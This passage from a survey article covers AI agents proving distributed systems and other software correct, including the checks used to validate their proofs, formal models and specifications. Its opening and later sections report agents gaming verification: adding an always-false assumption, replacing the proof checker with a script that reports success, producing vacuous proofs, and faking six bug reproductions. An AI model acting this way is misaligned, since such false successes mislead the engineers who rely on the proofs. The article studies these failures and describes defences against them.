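The *audit* is a script that inspects each finished proof. Without it, only 7 of the 21 runs produced genuine proofs. Another 9 still contained placeholders or unproved axioms, and 5 ended in vacuous theorems, which are true but prove nothing useful. In one of these 5, the check for whether to accept a write always returned "no". A store like this still counts as a refinement, as does one that never replies. The script looks for placeholders, added axioms, changes to the specification and five patterns of vacuous proof. It uses no language model, but its patterns come from tricks the team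 had already seen, so it could miss a new one.

Agents have also tried to cheat in other ways. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can write proofs about TLA+ descriptions of real systems. One agent added an assumption that is always false, from which any theorem follows. Another replaced the proof checker with a script that reported success without checking anything. The team now locks the specification and rechecks every proof on a clean copy of the tools. A checker protects against a language model's mistakes only if the agent cannot change the checker, the theorem or its assumptions.

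IDS has limits that the audit doesn't address. People have to write the specifications, and the six new ones took an expert a few days. None of them covers adding or removing computers, other configuration changes, or fault recovery. As with the counter, the translation to OCaml and the runtime are unproved, and the team had to fix a network bug in the runtime for its experiments. Apart from the stores, the team tried IDS on only one distributed system, the lock from IronFleet, which IDS rebuilt and proved in Dafny from the original specification.

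*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) later improved how such a method reacts to failure. When an agent fails to prove something in Lean, it reports the reason, which may be that it lacked a fact, that the claim is false, or that the whole plan is flawed. A coordinator that sees the entire proof can then delete a bad branch of the plan, where older systems would keep splitting it into smaller claims. If a counterexample shows that the code is wrong, the coordinator sends the code back for repair. MAESTRO solved 76 of the 77 problems in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms, and IDS solved 65. The comparison is rough because IDS worked on the Dafny version, and neither score measures performance on distributed systems.

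### A lock library that its author never read

In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) describes lease client, a small library he built in a more ordinary engineering setting. Like the lock server, it lets programs on different machines take turns using a shared resource. A *lease* is a lock that expires, so a program that crashes cannot keep it forever. The library records who holds the lease in one of two Amazon databases, Aurora DSQL or DynamoDB. Brooker spent about three hours on the project, and the AI agent Kiro spent about a day. He has not read any of the implementation.

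What he relies on is a specification, which sets out the protocol, its assumptions, the behaviour it expects from the databases and the properties it should have. Three of these properties are:

- At most one client holds a lease that it judges to be valid.
- Each new lease has a higher number than the one before.
- A *fenced write*, which the database accepts only from the current owner of the lease, never succeeds for anyone else.

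The first property depends on time. A program could check its lease, stall until it expires, and then continue while another program holds the lock. So the library requires programs to act within a set time after checking. Fenced writes don't depend on clocks, but they protect only data in the same database as the lease.

Brooker put the lease algorithm into a core that does no networking, and applied several methods to it. First, a tool called Aeneas translates the core's code from Rust into Lean, where proofs show that it never stops with an internal error and that it handles its time limits correctly. These proofs cover little of how several clients interact, so the project also has a formal model of the whole protocol, written in a Lean-based tool called Veil. A model checker explored all 10,198,126 states of a small instance with two clients and found none in which both held a valid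 lease. This check covered concurrency and failures that are hard to treat in the translated code, but only up to the size of the instance.

Inductive invariants remove that bound by establishing the first property in the Veil model for instances of every size. The code might not follow the Veil model, so a refinement proof links the model to the Lean translation of the core. Brooker uses this proof to obtain the second and third properties for the code.

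Tests with simulated faults cover more of the software than the proofs do. They run the core and the code that drives it against a simulated database, with injected failures and delays, and force 15 rare transitions. At every step, the Lean code from the model check also tests whether the current state is legal. A disagreement between the Lean code and the running software would point to a mistake in the software or in the formal model.

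Like Agarwal and colleagues, Brooker worries about vacuous results. One precaution is to break something on purpose and check that the proofs, the model check and the simulations fail. Another is to give the model checker the false claim that no second session ever acquires the lock. If the checker found no violation, the lock in the formal model would never pass from one session to another, and the first property would be trivially true.

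Several gaps remain. The proofs about the code depend on Aeneas translating Rust correctly, and the proof for instances of every size also depends on the solver cvc5 being correct. The simulated database behaves as Brooker expects DSQL and DynamoDB to behave, so the tests would miss an error in that expectation. The proofs and tests show only that the code matches the specification, which is of little use if programmers expect something else from the library. Brooker thinks the code probably has fewer bugs for its size than anything he has written in 30 years, but the library is new, so this is a forecast. He would not put this much effort into most business software.

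### Consensus, reconfiguration and recovery

The lease client keeps the record of who owns the lock in a database that somebody else runs. Building such a database requires *consensus*, meaning that replicas agree on one order of commands even when some of them fail. Raft is one protocol for this.

*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, October 2026) reports that an AI agent designed a new consensus protocol, wrote it in Go and proved its safety in Lean in about 24 hours and for about $199. The protocol, A-GREEMENT, treats keys differently depending on how often clients use them; for example, writes to rarely used keys normally bypass the leader. In tests with simulated long-distance delays, it responded 12.2% faster on average than the best alternative when half the requests were writes, and 33.3% faster when 5% were.

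The theorem is that the system is *linearizable*, meaning that clients get answers they could have got from a single computer handling one command at a time, in an order that respects real time. It covers less than the Raft proof in Verdi, which was about code that runs. Here the agent describes the protocol a second time in Lean and proves the theorem about that description, so a mistake in the Go code could go unnoticed. Researchers also have to check by hand that the Lean description matches the intended protocol. The proof covers only safety. The protocol can replace a failed leader, but it assumes that the set of replicas is fixed and that a crashed replica never comes back.

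Burgelin and colleagues also gave the agent hand-checked notes on 22 consensus papers, a framework for the Go code, and a Lean library with definitions and sample proofs. When they gave an ordinary agent only an existing codebase and 20 rounds of performance tests, its final protocol was barely faster than the best one in that codebase. Many of its versions could stop serving clients while a majority of the replicas was still running. They conclude that such a search still needs a human expert before, during and after it.

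The Lean work also found four previously unreported safety flaws in published protocols. In EPaxos Revisited, for example, replicas could execute two conflicting commands in opposite orders. An agent that cannot complete a proof starts looking for a counterexample, so failed proofs can help find flaws.

Other teams have started from systems that companies already use. Cheng and colleagues gave agents TLA+ descriptions of such systems and the properties to prove, but no hints about the invariants. They had removed the problems that agents find easy. According to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by a co-author, the easy problems now include Paxos, the classic consensus protocol, and a version of it that tolerates computers that behave arbitrarily. The best language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 hard problems.

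For the version of Raft in etcd, a widely used store, GPT-6.1 Sol proved that a term has at most one leader and that replicas' logs match as Raft requires. It could not prove that committed commands are consistent across replicas and never get lost, which is what users of a store most need. On ZooKeeper, which many distributed systems use for coordination, success again depended on choosing a good invariant. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines without proving either of two properties about leaders. GPT-6 Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and certain messages in transit alike, as claims of support for a leader, which let it reuse one argument for many kinds of step.

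Cheng and colleagues' agents also proved all the target properties of several *write-ahead logs*, in which a database records each change before making it, so that it can restore its data after a crash. Engineers had checked these designs thoroughly with model checkers, but nobody had proved them correct. The proofs cover the designs in TLA+, so the database code could still differ from those designs.

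In *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, had Claude Fable 5.2 derive TLA+ models from the Raft code of etcd and HashiCorp. Its team reviewed the safety properties by hand, then alternated between model checking, testing and attempts at proof, and fixed the bugs they found. The final proofs show, among other properties, that every new leader has all the committed commands. They cover snapshots, which let a replica catch up without replaying every old command, and for etcd they also cover reconfiguration, which changes the set of replicas.

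These proofs go further than those of Cheng and colleagues' agents, partly because the team designed its formal models to be easy to prove things about. The etcd and HashiCorp models in *TLAPS-Bench* were built instead for comparison with runs of the real code. Antithesis also compared its models with real runs, and refined them until they agreed with every test run of the patched code. The proofs apply to the two libraries only to the extent that the models also match runs nobody has tested.

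## Whether the formal model matches the running code

A proof about a formal model applies to a program only if the model allows everything the program can do. A proof checker cannot test this condition for a model written separately from the program, because the proof does not include the program.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a recent example in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs are real, but point out that the formal model is only the language model's interpretation of the code. It might leave out an error path, and every proof would still pass. That matters less for finding bugs, because a programmer can check each suspected bug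 against the code. Showing that there are no bugs requires a reason to believe that the formal model covers the code.

Engineers can connect a formal model to the running code by translating the program into the proof checker's language with fixed rules, generating the program from code they have already proved correct, or proving that the program refines the model. They can also compare the model with recordings of real runs, which usually takes less work but covers only those runs.

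### Translating Rust into Lean

Aeneas, the translator that Brooker used for the lease client, turns Rust programs into Lean definitions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) applies it to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows.

One example is a function that replaces a number x with its remainder after division by 3,329. To avoid a slow division, the Rust code multiplies x by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 binary digits, which is almost the same as dividing by 3,329 and rounding down. It then subtracts 3,329 times this quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the remainder is 1,671.

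The Rust function overwrites x in memory. Lean functions cannot do that, so Aeneas produces one that takes the old value and returns the new one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains that this is safe because Rust guarantees that nothing else can access x while the function has permission to change it. Because 64-bit numbers can overflow, Aeneas also makes each multiplication in Lean return either a result or a failure. Ho and colleagues prove that if x is less than 6,658 (twice 3,329), the function never fails and always returns the right remainder.

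AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and the team verified about 16,700 lines of Rust, some of it experimental. One proof attempt exposed a bug in an existing implementation of FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys. A function was supposed to return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers were equal and 0 otherwise. It combined all the differences into one number, subtracted 1, and dropped the last 8 binary digits instead of the last 16. If one list contains only 0s and the other only 65,535s, the combined difference is 65,535. Subtracting 1 and dropping 8 digits leaves 255, so the function returns the value for equal lists.

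A translator can contain mistakes too. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) cites an independent analysis that found differences in meaning between some Rust code and its translation by another tool, Hax. But correcting a rule in a translator corrects every later translation that uses it, whereas correcting a formal model written by a language model doesn't improve the next one. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) reports that researchers have shown that the mathematical description of Rust behind Aeneas is faithful to how programs use memory, although the translator itself is still part of the trusted base.

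Aeneas does not support concurrency, so for a distributed system it can translate the code that handles a message on one computer, but it cannot model how the steps of several computers interleave. Someone must describe unsupported functions by hand. Klaus and colleagues sometimes rewrote a function in a form their tools could translate, so the proof is about the rewritten function.

Most simulations use floating-point numbers, which Aeneas does not support either. *AutoSpec* (2026) extends Aeneas to replace selected number types with exact mathematical ones, so theorems about the resulting model do not cover rounding.

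### Generating the code or proving refinement

The Verdi team wrote its systems in Rocq, as did Agarwal and colleagues' agents. A tool then converted the systems into OCaml, so there is no separately written program to compare with the proof. Some widely used cryptographic code, including code in Firefox, is also generated from programs written in languages designed for proofs. But Ho and colleagues report that engineers are wary of such code and worry they could not maintain it.

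A refinement proof lets programmers keep their own code. It shows that every run of the code corresponds to a run the formal model allows, which MIT's course notes write as "traces of code ⊆ traces of spec". The IronFleet team wrote such a proof by hand, and the lease client has one for its core. These proofs are difficult because they must account for every detail of the code that could affect the result.

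An easier option is to write the program twice. Brooker and Desai describe how Amazon did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The team proved security properties of a Dafny version, then tested whether the production Rust version gave the same answers. This works well when each input has one correct answer. In a distributed system, the answer can depend on which message arrives first, so engineers need to check whether a run is one of the many that the formal model allows.

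### SysMoBench

Engineers use *trace validation* to check whether a formal model matches the running code. They add logging statements to the code, run it, and check whether the model has a matching run. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test how well language models can describe existing software in TLA+.

The benchmark has eleven systems, each with 175 to 5,360 lines of source code. Four are parts of the operating system Asterinas, such as locks that stop two threads from changing the same data. Four more are distributed systems: the Raft implementations of etcd and Redis, leader election in ZooKeeper, and a replication protocol called CURP. The tool PGo generated the remaining three: a queue, a lock server and a key-value store.

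Each TLA+ model goes through four phases. In TLA+, an *action* is a kind of step, such as receiving a vote. The results are from a 2026 article the benchmark's team wrote for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers.

| Phase | What it measures | Results for plain language models |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the TLA+ parser accepts the text | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime | Share of actions that the model checker TLC can run without errors | 30% to 92% |
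| Conformance | Agreement with recorded runs of the real code | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | Share of required safety and liveness properties that hold | About 41% on average |

The first two phases don't depend on what the real code does. When the team asked Claude to describe etcd's version of Raft, its description passed both phases, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd. Language models have seen many TLA+ descriptions of well-known protocols in training, so they can reproduce one without working out how a particular program behaves.

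Scores also depend heavily on the system. In the 2025 tests, all four language models scored at least 80% for conformance on the simplest lock. On etcd's Raft, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a TLA+ model that reached the conformance phase, where it scored 7.69%. Across the benchmark, the TLA+ models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties but only 8.3% of the safety properties, often because a fairness assumption was missing or wrong.

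### Two mistakes about ZooKeeper

The SIGOPS article describes two errors in Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model of ZooKeeper. During an election, each ZooKeeper server keeps a table of the latest vote from every other server, so a new vote from server 2 overwrites its old one. Sonnet's model stores the votes in a set and never removes any. If server 2 votes for itself and later for server 3, the table contains only the vote for server 3, but the set contains both. When the model later counts votes, it could count server 2 for both candidates.

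The other error concerns messages from a newer round of the election. When the real code receives one, it first moves its round counter forward and then processes the message. Sonnet combined these steps into one action that required the message's round to be no later than the server's. In the model, a server in round 1 could therefore never process a message from round 2, although this happens in every real election round.

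For a safety proof, a model that leaves out real behaviour is more dangerous than one that adds extra behaviour, because it can let someone prove a property that the real code violates. The fused action leaves out real behaviour. The set of votes adds impossible states but also leaves out the real state in which only the new vote remains.

*Transition validation* shows which action is wrong. The team cuts each recording into triples that consist of the state before a step, the action, and the state after it. For the change of vote, a triple might be:

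- Before: server 1 has a vote from server 2 for server 2.
- Action: server 1 receives a new vote from server 2, for server 3.
- After: server 1 has only the vote from server 2 for server 3.

TLC starts the TLA+ model in the "before" state and checks whether the action can lead to the "after" state. Sonnet's action leads to a state with both votes, so this triple fails. Because TLC checks each triple separately, every action gets its own pass rate.

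### Specula

AI agents that can run tools and correct their own work do much better. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied SysMoBench's tests to five other systems, including MongoDB. Claude Code scored 70% on conformance, and 75% with the standard TLA+ tools. The team's own agent, also called Specula, scored 100% in all four phases with the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also gets full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench's original systems, according to the SIGOPS article. Several people worked on both the benchmark and the agent.

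Specula reads the code, its history and users' bug reports, then writes a TLA+ model and adds logging to the code. When a logged run doesn't fit the model, Specula has to repair the model, as it did for all 48 systems the team studied. An easy but wrong repair is to make the model allow too much. For example, if the model let every server vote for anyone at any time, all recorded elections would fit it.

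Specula made this kind of mistake with the version of Raft in Kudu, a data store. Its repaired TLA+ model had a server replace the end of its log with whatever the leader sent. This fitted the recordings, but if an old message arrived late, the server would delete already committed entries. TLC found the error when it checked the model against one of Raft's safety properties. The correct repair deletes entries only if they conflict with the leader's. Specula therefore alternates between trace validation, which catches missing behaviour, and model checking, which catches behaviour that breaks the expected properties.

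In the 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for at least five years. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and $57. Specula tries to reproduce each suspected bug in the real code, so a mistake in the TLA+ model rarely leads to a false report. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the agent faked six reproductions by putting the running system into an illegal state.

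### Runs that nobody recorded

Even a perfect conformance score covers only the code that ran during recording. In one SysMoBench run, an action of an Asterinas lock had no triples because the tests never ran that code. Recordings also leave out details. SysMoBench sometimes represents a server's log by only its length and the term of its last entry, so a triple cannot show whether an action correctly handles an entry in the middle of the log.

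More recordings help, but they cannot cover every order in which several computers can take their steps. Many orders lead to the same states, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Like any other test, trace validation can show that the formal model and the code disagree, but not that they always agree. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a formal guarantee and may have missed differences between Specula's TLA+ models and the code.

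Even with a perfect score, the claim that a theorem about the TLA+ model applies to the code is based on a sample of runs, as it is for Antithesis's Raft proofs.

### Checking logs at Amazon and Microsoft

Companies can check a larger sample of behavior by including systems in everyday use. Many of Amazon's engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so teams there also use P, the language they used to describe the new S3 design. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks logs from the real system against the P specification. Brooker and Desai say it works on logs from both testing and production. Production logs can contain situations that no tester thought of, but PObserve can find a violation in them only after it has happened.

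Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework is software for building cloud services that several organisations can share without trusting the cloud provider. Its developers thought full formal verification would take too much time and expertise up front. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes how they wrote a TLA+ specification and used trace validation to compare it with the production code. They credit this approach with preventing six bugs.

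### When the code changes

Software keeps changing after verification. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis asks how to keep code and TLA+ specifications consistent as the code evolves. If a team wrote its formal model separately, the proof still passes after the code changes, even if the model no longer describes the program. If a tool translates the code into the model, it translates the changed code again, and the proof checker can reject the old proof. This is safer, but even a harmless change can require work on the proof.

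Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often a program's original correctness proof still passes, unedited, after the code changes. They made 458 changes to the code for 185 short programming tasks in Lean, each with a separate proof that the new version always returns the same result as the old one. Some of the original correctness proofs were written by people and came with the benchmark, and the others came from three language models specialised in proofs.

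| Change to the code | People's proofs that still passed | Language models' proofs that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2% | 10–25% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18% | 55–61% |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 67% | 88–100% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18% | 20–25% |

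The columns cover different sets of tasks. On the tasks with both kinds of proof, the language models' proofs still passed more often, by 16 to 20 percentage points overall. But each language model had only 21 to 25 such tasks, all short and without recursion. The language models were also small, so the results may not carry over to the agents that prove properties of whole systems.

Many of the broken proofs were easy to fix. For example, one Lean proof starts by replacing a function's name with its body. Once the body has moved into a helper, this step produces only a call to the helper, and the next step fails. Adding the helper's name to the proof repaired 109 of the 139 failures where this kind of edit was possible.

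Programmers can also keep the old proof and prove the new code equivalent to the old, so that the original theorem applies to both. Mandiga and Li had such equivalence proofs but chose to leave them out of the test. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* presents a way to generate such proofs automatically for Rust code, using Aeneas. Mandiga and Li's automatic search for equivalence proofs, however, failed on 72 of the 122 operand swaps it tried, almost all in recursive functions, where the proof often needs induction.

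Proving equivalence doesn't help when programmers change what the code does. In the SymCrypt project, AI agents repair the proofs as the code and tools change, which Ho and colleagues say removes much of the tedium. The agents need a person's approval to edit the code, the axioms or the specification while working on a proof.

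## Whether the specification says what people want

A team that wants a distributed store might start with the single requirement that any value a read returns must have been written earlier by a client. A store that refuses all writes and answers every read with an error meets this requirement vacuously, because its reads never return a value. A proof checker accepts the theorem that this store meets the requirement, because the theorem is true.

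Well-known guarantees can be just as easy to satisfy. A store is *eventually consistent* if its replicas eventually agree. *Safety and Liveness*, a blog post on database guarantees, points out that a store meets this definition even if it answers every read with 42 or accepts only every thousandth write.

### How specifications go wrong

The store can illustrate four kinds of mistake:

- A requirement is missing. Nothing in the team's specification obliges the store to accept writes.
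- A conclusion is too weak. If a read may return any value that a client has written, the store can return the first one forever. The team wanted the latest.
- Nothing satisfies an assumption. Suppose the proof assumes that different writes have different version numbers, and the specification expresses this as "for all writes a and b, version(a) ≠ version(b)". This forgets the case where a and b are the same write. No version number differs from itself, so the assumption is false as soon as anyone writes anything, and the theorem covers only stores that nobody has written to.
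- A definition doesn't mean what its name suggests. Suppose the team proves that the store never loses a committed write, but defines "committed" as "stored on every replica". The store could still lose writes that it has confirmed to customers.

A specification can also be too strong. If it requires too much of the output, correct code fails verification, which wastes time but does not mislead anyone. If it excludes inputs that customers will use, the proof succeeds but does not cover those inputs.

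Experts make such mistakes too. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues tested the specifications of six formally verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, and found ten errors. They also describe how Notional Finance discovered in January 2022 that a formally verified program it was already running would let someone spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed it.

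### Translating mathematics into Lean

When an AI agent writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, checking the proof does not expose a bad specification. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of finding the bug.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models preserve mistakes when they translate mathematical reasoning into Lean. Lean can catch a mistake only if the translation preserves it. One step in the test starts from 3<sup>x</sup> = 5 and wrongly concludes that 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45, so a faithful translation would be false and therefore unprovable. Kimina, a language model specialised in such translations, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and any conclusion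 follows from an impossible assumption, including 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. When the step contained the correct value, Kimina declared x to be a real number.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had checked, and had GPT-5.2 make each one false with a small change. Eight language models translated both versions, and a ninth tried to prove or refute each translation. If the ninth could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected the mistake. All four specialised translators (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) often did this. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but also made the most silent corrections on the harder problems. This may be a side effect of training on correct Lean proofs. The other four translators, which were larger general-purpose models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and GPT-5.2),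 made fewer silent corrections.

The test can miss bad translations because it checks only whether the translation is true. A translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

Lean's error messages can lead a translation system to silently correct mistakes in the original proof. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the product made no sense and the translation did not compile. The system then revised the translation until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake.

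In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this feedback on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were accepted. With Lean's error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, of which 127 were accepted. Feedback produced many more accepted translations, but the number that compiled and were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

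When the agent also had search and a drafting tool, 87.2% of its translations compiled and 57.7% were acceptable. (An earlier version of the paper gave 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections as real errors. One translation had a condition about every loop in a region, but the formula never used the loop, so the condition was always true. Another translated a textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. It went wrong because of a misleading definition in Lean's mathematics library, which gives every square matrix an "inverse" and uses the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but lacks the identity, so the translation is false and can't be proved.

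Newer language models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own. Most of the rejections seem to be the judge's mistakes, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed all 54 and found only 4 translation errors. The true number may be higher, because Claude was partly reviewing its own work, nobody checked the accepted translations, and the textbooks are public.

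As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less likely to be correct. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of the good translations and 10% of the bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of those it rejects are actually bad. If only 1% are bad, just 8% of those it rejects are.

### Specifying programs

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. In a simple example, a program must find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The answer is 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only that the list have a 20 at the returned position also accepts 3.

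The team tested the specifications on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and incorrect outputs. Many of these cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. For three models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, the figures were between 21.5% and 25.5%. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones.

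An agent can write a wrong specification even when it can solve the problem. The team looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified wrongly and that have a single correct answer for each input. Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. It was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, and approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores for Rocq, but these are harder to interpret. Six language models wrote specifications for 164 short programming tasks. To pass, a specification had to compile, and a language model had to prove in Rocq that it accepts every correct example, on average 756 per task. It failed if the language model could prove that it accepts a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest with 28%, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored about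 15%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest with 1.2%. When experts wrote the specifications, the proofs for the correct examples succeeded on only 30% of the tasks. Gemini's score is close to that, so it probably reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of its specifications.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, each with a specification and proof written by a language model. Only 42.3% passed further checks that the specification was not trivial, gave the right verdict on examples, and was provably equivalent to a reference specification. In one failure, a function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for [1, 2] and [3] the function could return [9].

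The 42.3% is probably too pessimistic. Only 104 specifications were trivial, and more than half of those that failed a check failed only because Verus could not prove them equivalent to the reference. Those specifications may still be correct, and sometimes the reference was wrong. The team reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36.

Wang and colleagues used mostly older language models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. None of these three studies of program specifications tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably do better, judging by their results on mathematics.

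### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, but there are several ways to look for mismatches.

A *possibility proof* shows that a wanted behaviour can happen, for example that a client can write 5 and then read 5. If the team tries to prove this from the specification and its assumptions, it will find the mistake about version numbers, because no run with a write satisfies the assumptions. If it tries to prove the same about the formal model of the store, it will find that the store refuses all writes. One of the lease client's checks works this way. But a possibility proof doesn't show how often the behaviour happens, so the store that accepts only every thousandth write would pass.

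Goldweber and colleagues also recommend trying to prove that the specification allows something unwanted, such as a run in which the store refuses every write. If the proof succeeds, the specification needs another requirement. This works before any code exists, but somebody has to think of the unwanted behaviour. They also have a tool that finds some common mistakes without anyone having to do this, by looking for outputs that do not depend on the input. For example, it can flag a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order, because a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

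In *mutation testing*, the team deliberately introduces a change, such as making the store ignore every write, and checks whether anything breaks. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't rule out that behaviour. A proof can also fail just because its steps no longer fit the changed code. In *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues made random changes to the formal models in two case studies. The specifications detected only 40% of the changes in one and 60% in the other.

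Goldweber and colleagues also change the specification and leave the code alone. The team could replace "a value that a client wrote" with "the latest value that a client wrote". If the original code still passes, it does more than the original specification requires, and the team can decide whether to require it. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) use a similar test to grade TLA+ specifications written by language models. A specification can earn the top grade only if a small alteration to its correctness property makes the model checker report a violation. Their own language model achieved this on 9 of 30 problems. Mutation testing compares the specification with the code, so it cannot reveal a requirement missing from both.

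*Running the specification on examples* doesn't need a proof, and a failure is easy to understand. Verus specifications normally can't be run, so Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues extended Verus to turn them into ordinary code. To measure what examples miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 known changes to specifications that were equivalent to their references.

| Effect of the change | Changes made | Detected by examples |
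|---|---|---|
| Excludes valid inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Allows invalid inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Allows wrong outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Excludes correct outputs | 72 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the examples gave only one correct output for each input, and the stricter specifications still accepted it. They rejected other correct outputs, but none of those were in the examples. This is a serious limitation for distributed stores, where the same read can have several correct answers.

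In an *independent restatement*, two authors write the specification separately, and a tool tries to prove the two versions equivalent. A proof covers all inputs, and a real difference means that at least one version is wrong. After Wang and colleagues added a missing guarantee to one reference specification, 10 of the 11 specifications that had disagreed with it became equivalent to it. However, two authors can share a misunderstanding. This is a particular risk with language models, because their errors are correlated, as Zhang and colleagues note.

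Finally, one can *question the person who wants the system*. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only that person can decide whether a specification is right. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the result could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. TiCoder, a tool, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. For the store, it might help to ask whether a customer who has just changed her address may still see the old one for a minute. Such questions can reveal a requirement missing from both the specification and the code, if the person knows the answer.

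### Whether specification will remain the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specification becomes the bottleneck. Before proving something about a queue shared by several threads, someone has to decide whether the theorem should be about memory errors, the order of items or threads blocking each other. They also have to decide whether to assume that memory can run out and which operations to treat as indivisible. Lahiri thinks the main difficulty is checking specifications rather than writing them. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, adds that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language is unlikely to solve the problem.

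The usual reply is that a specification is much shorter than the code and the proof, so people can review it carefully. IronFleet, for example, describes its key-value store in 34 lines. People can also reuse a good specification, as they did with Chapar's definition of causal consistency.

Short specifications can still be wrong, though. Lahiri describes one in Dafny for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists, but did not require the result to contain every shared element, so an empty list always satisfied it. An automated test easily found the mistake the reviewers had missed.

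The reply is mostly convincing for the consistency of a distributed store. Linearizability has a one-sentence definition that every new store can reuse. Researchers can test this definition thoroughly, and language models are getting better at writing such definitions in formal languages. The team still has to add a liveness property to rule out a store that never responds to requests.

The team also wants the store to work well for customers, but "working well" has no such definition. The team can turn parts of it into precise requirements, for example that 99% of reads take less than 20 milliseconds. But somebody has to choose that number and decide what the store should do when the network splits. The store could refuse some writes so that its replicas never disagree, or accept them and reconcile the differences later. Either design can have a correct proof, but a bank might prefer the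 first and an online shop the second. An AI agent can explain the options and draft both specifications. But customers may not know what they want until they have used the store, so the team has to watch how they use it and what they complain about, then perhaps change the specification and prove the store correct again.

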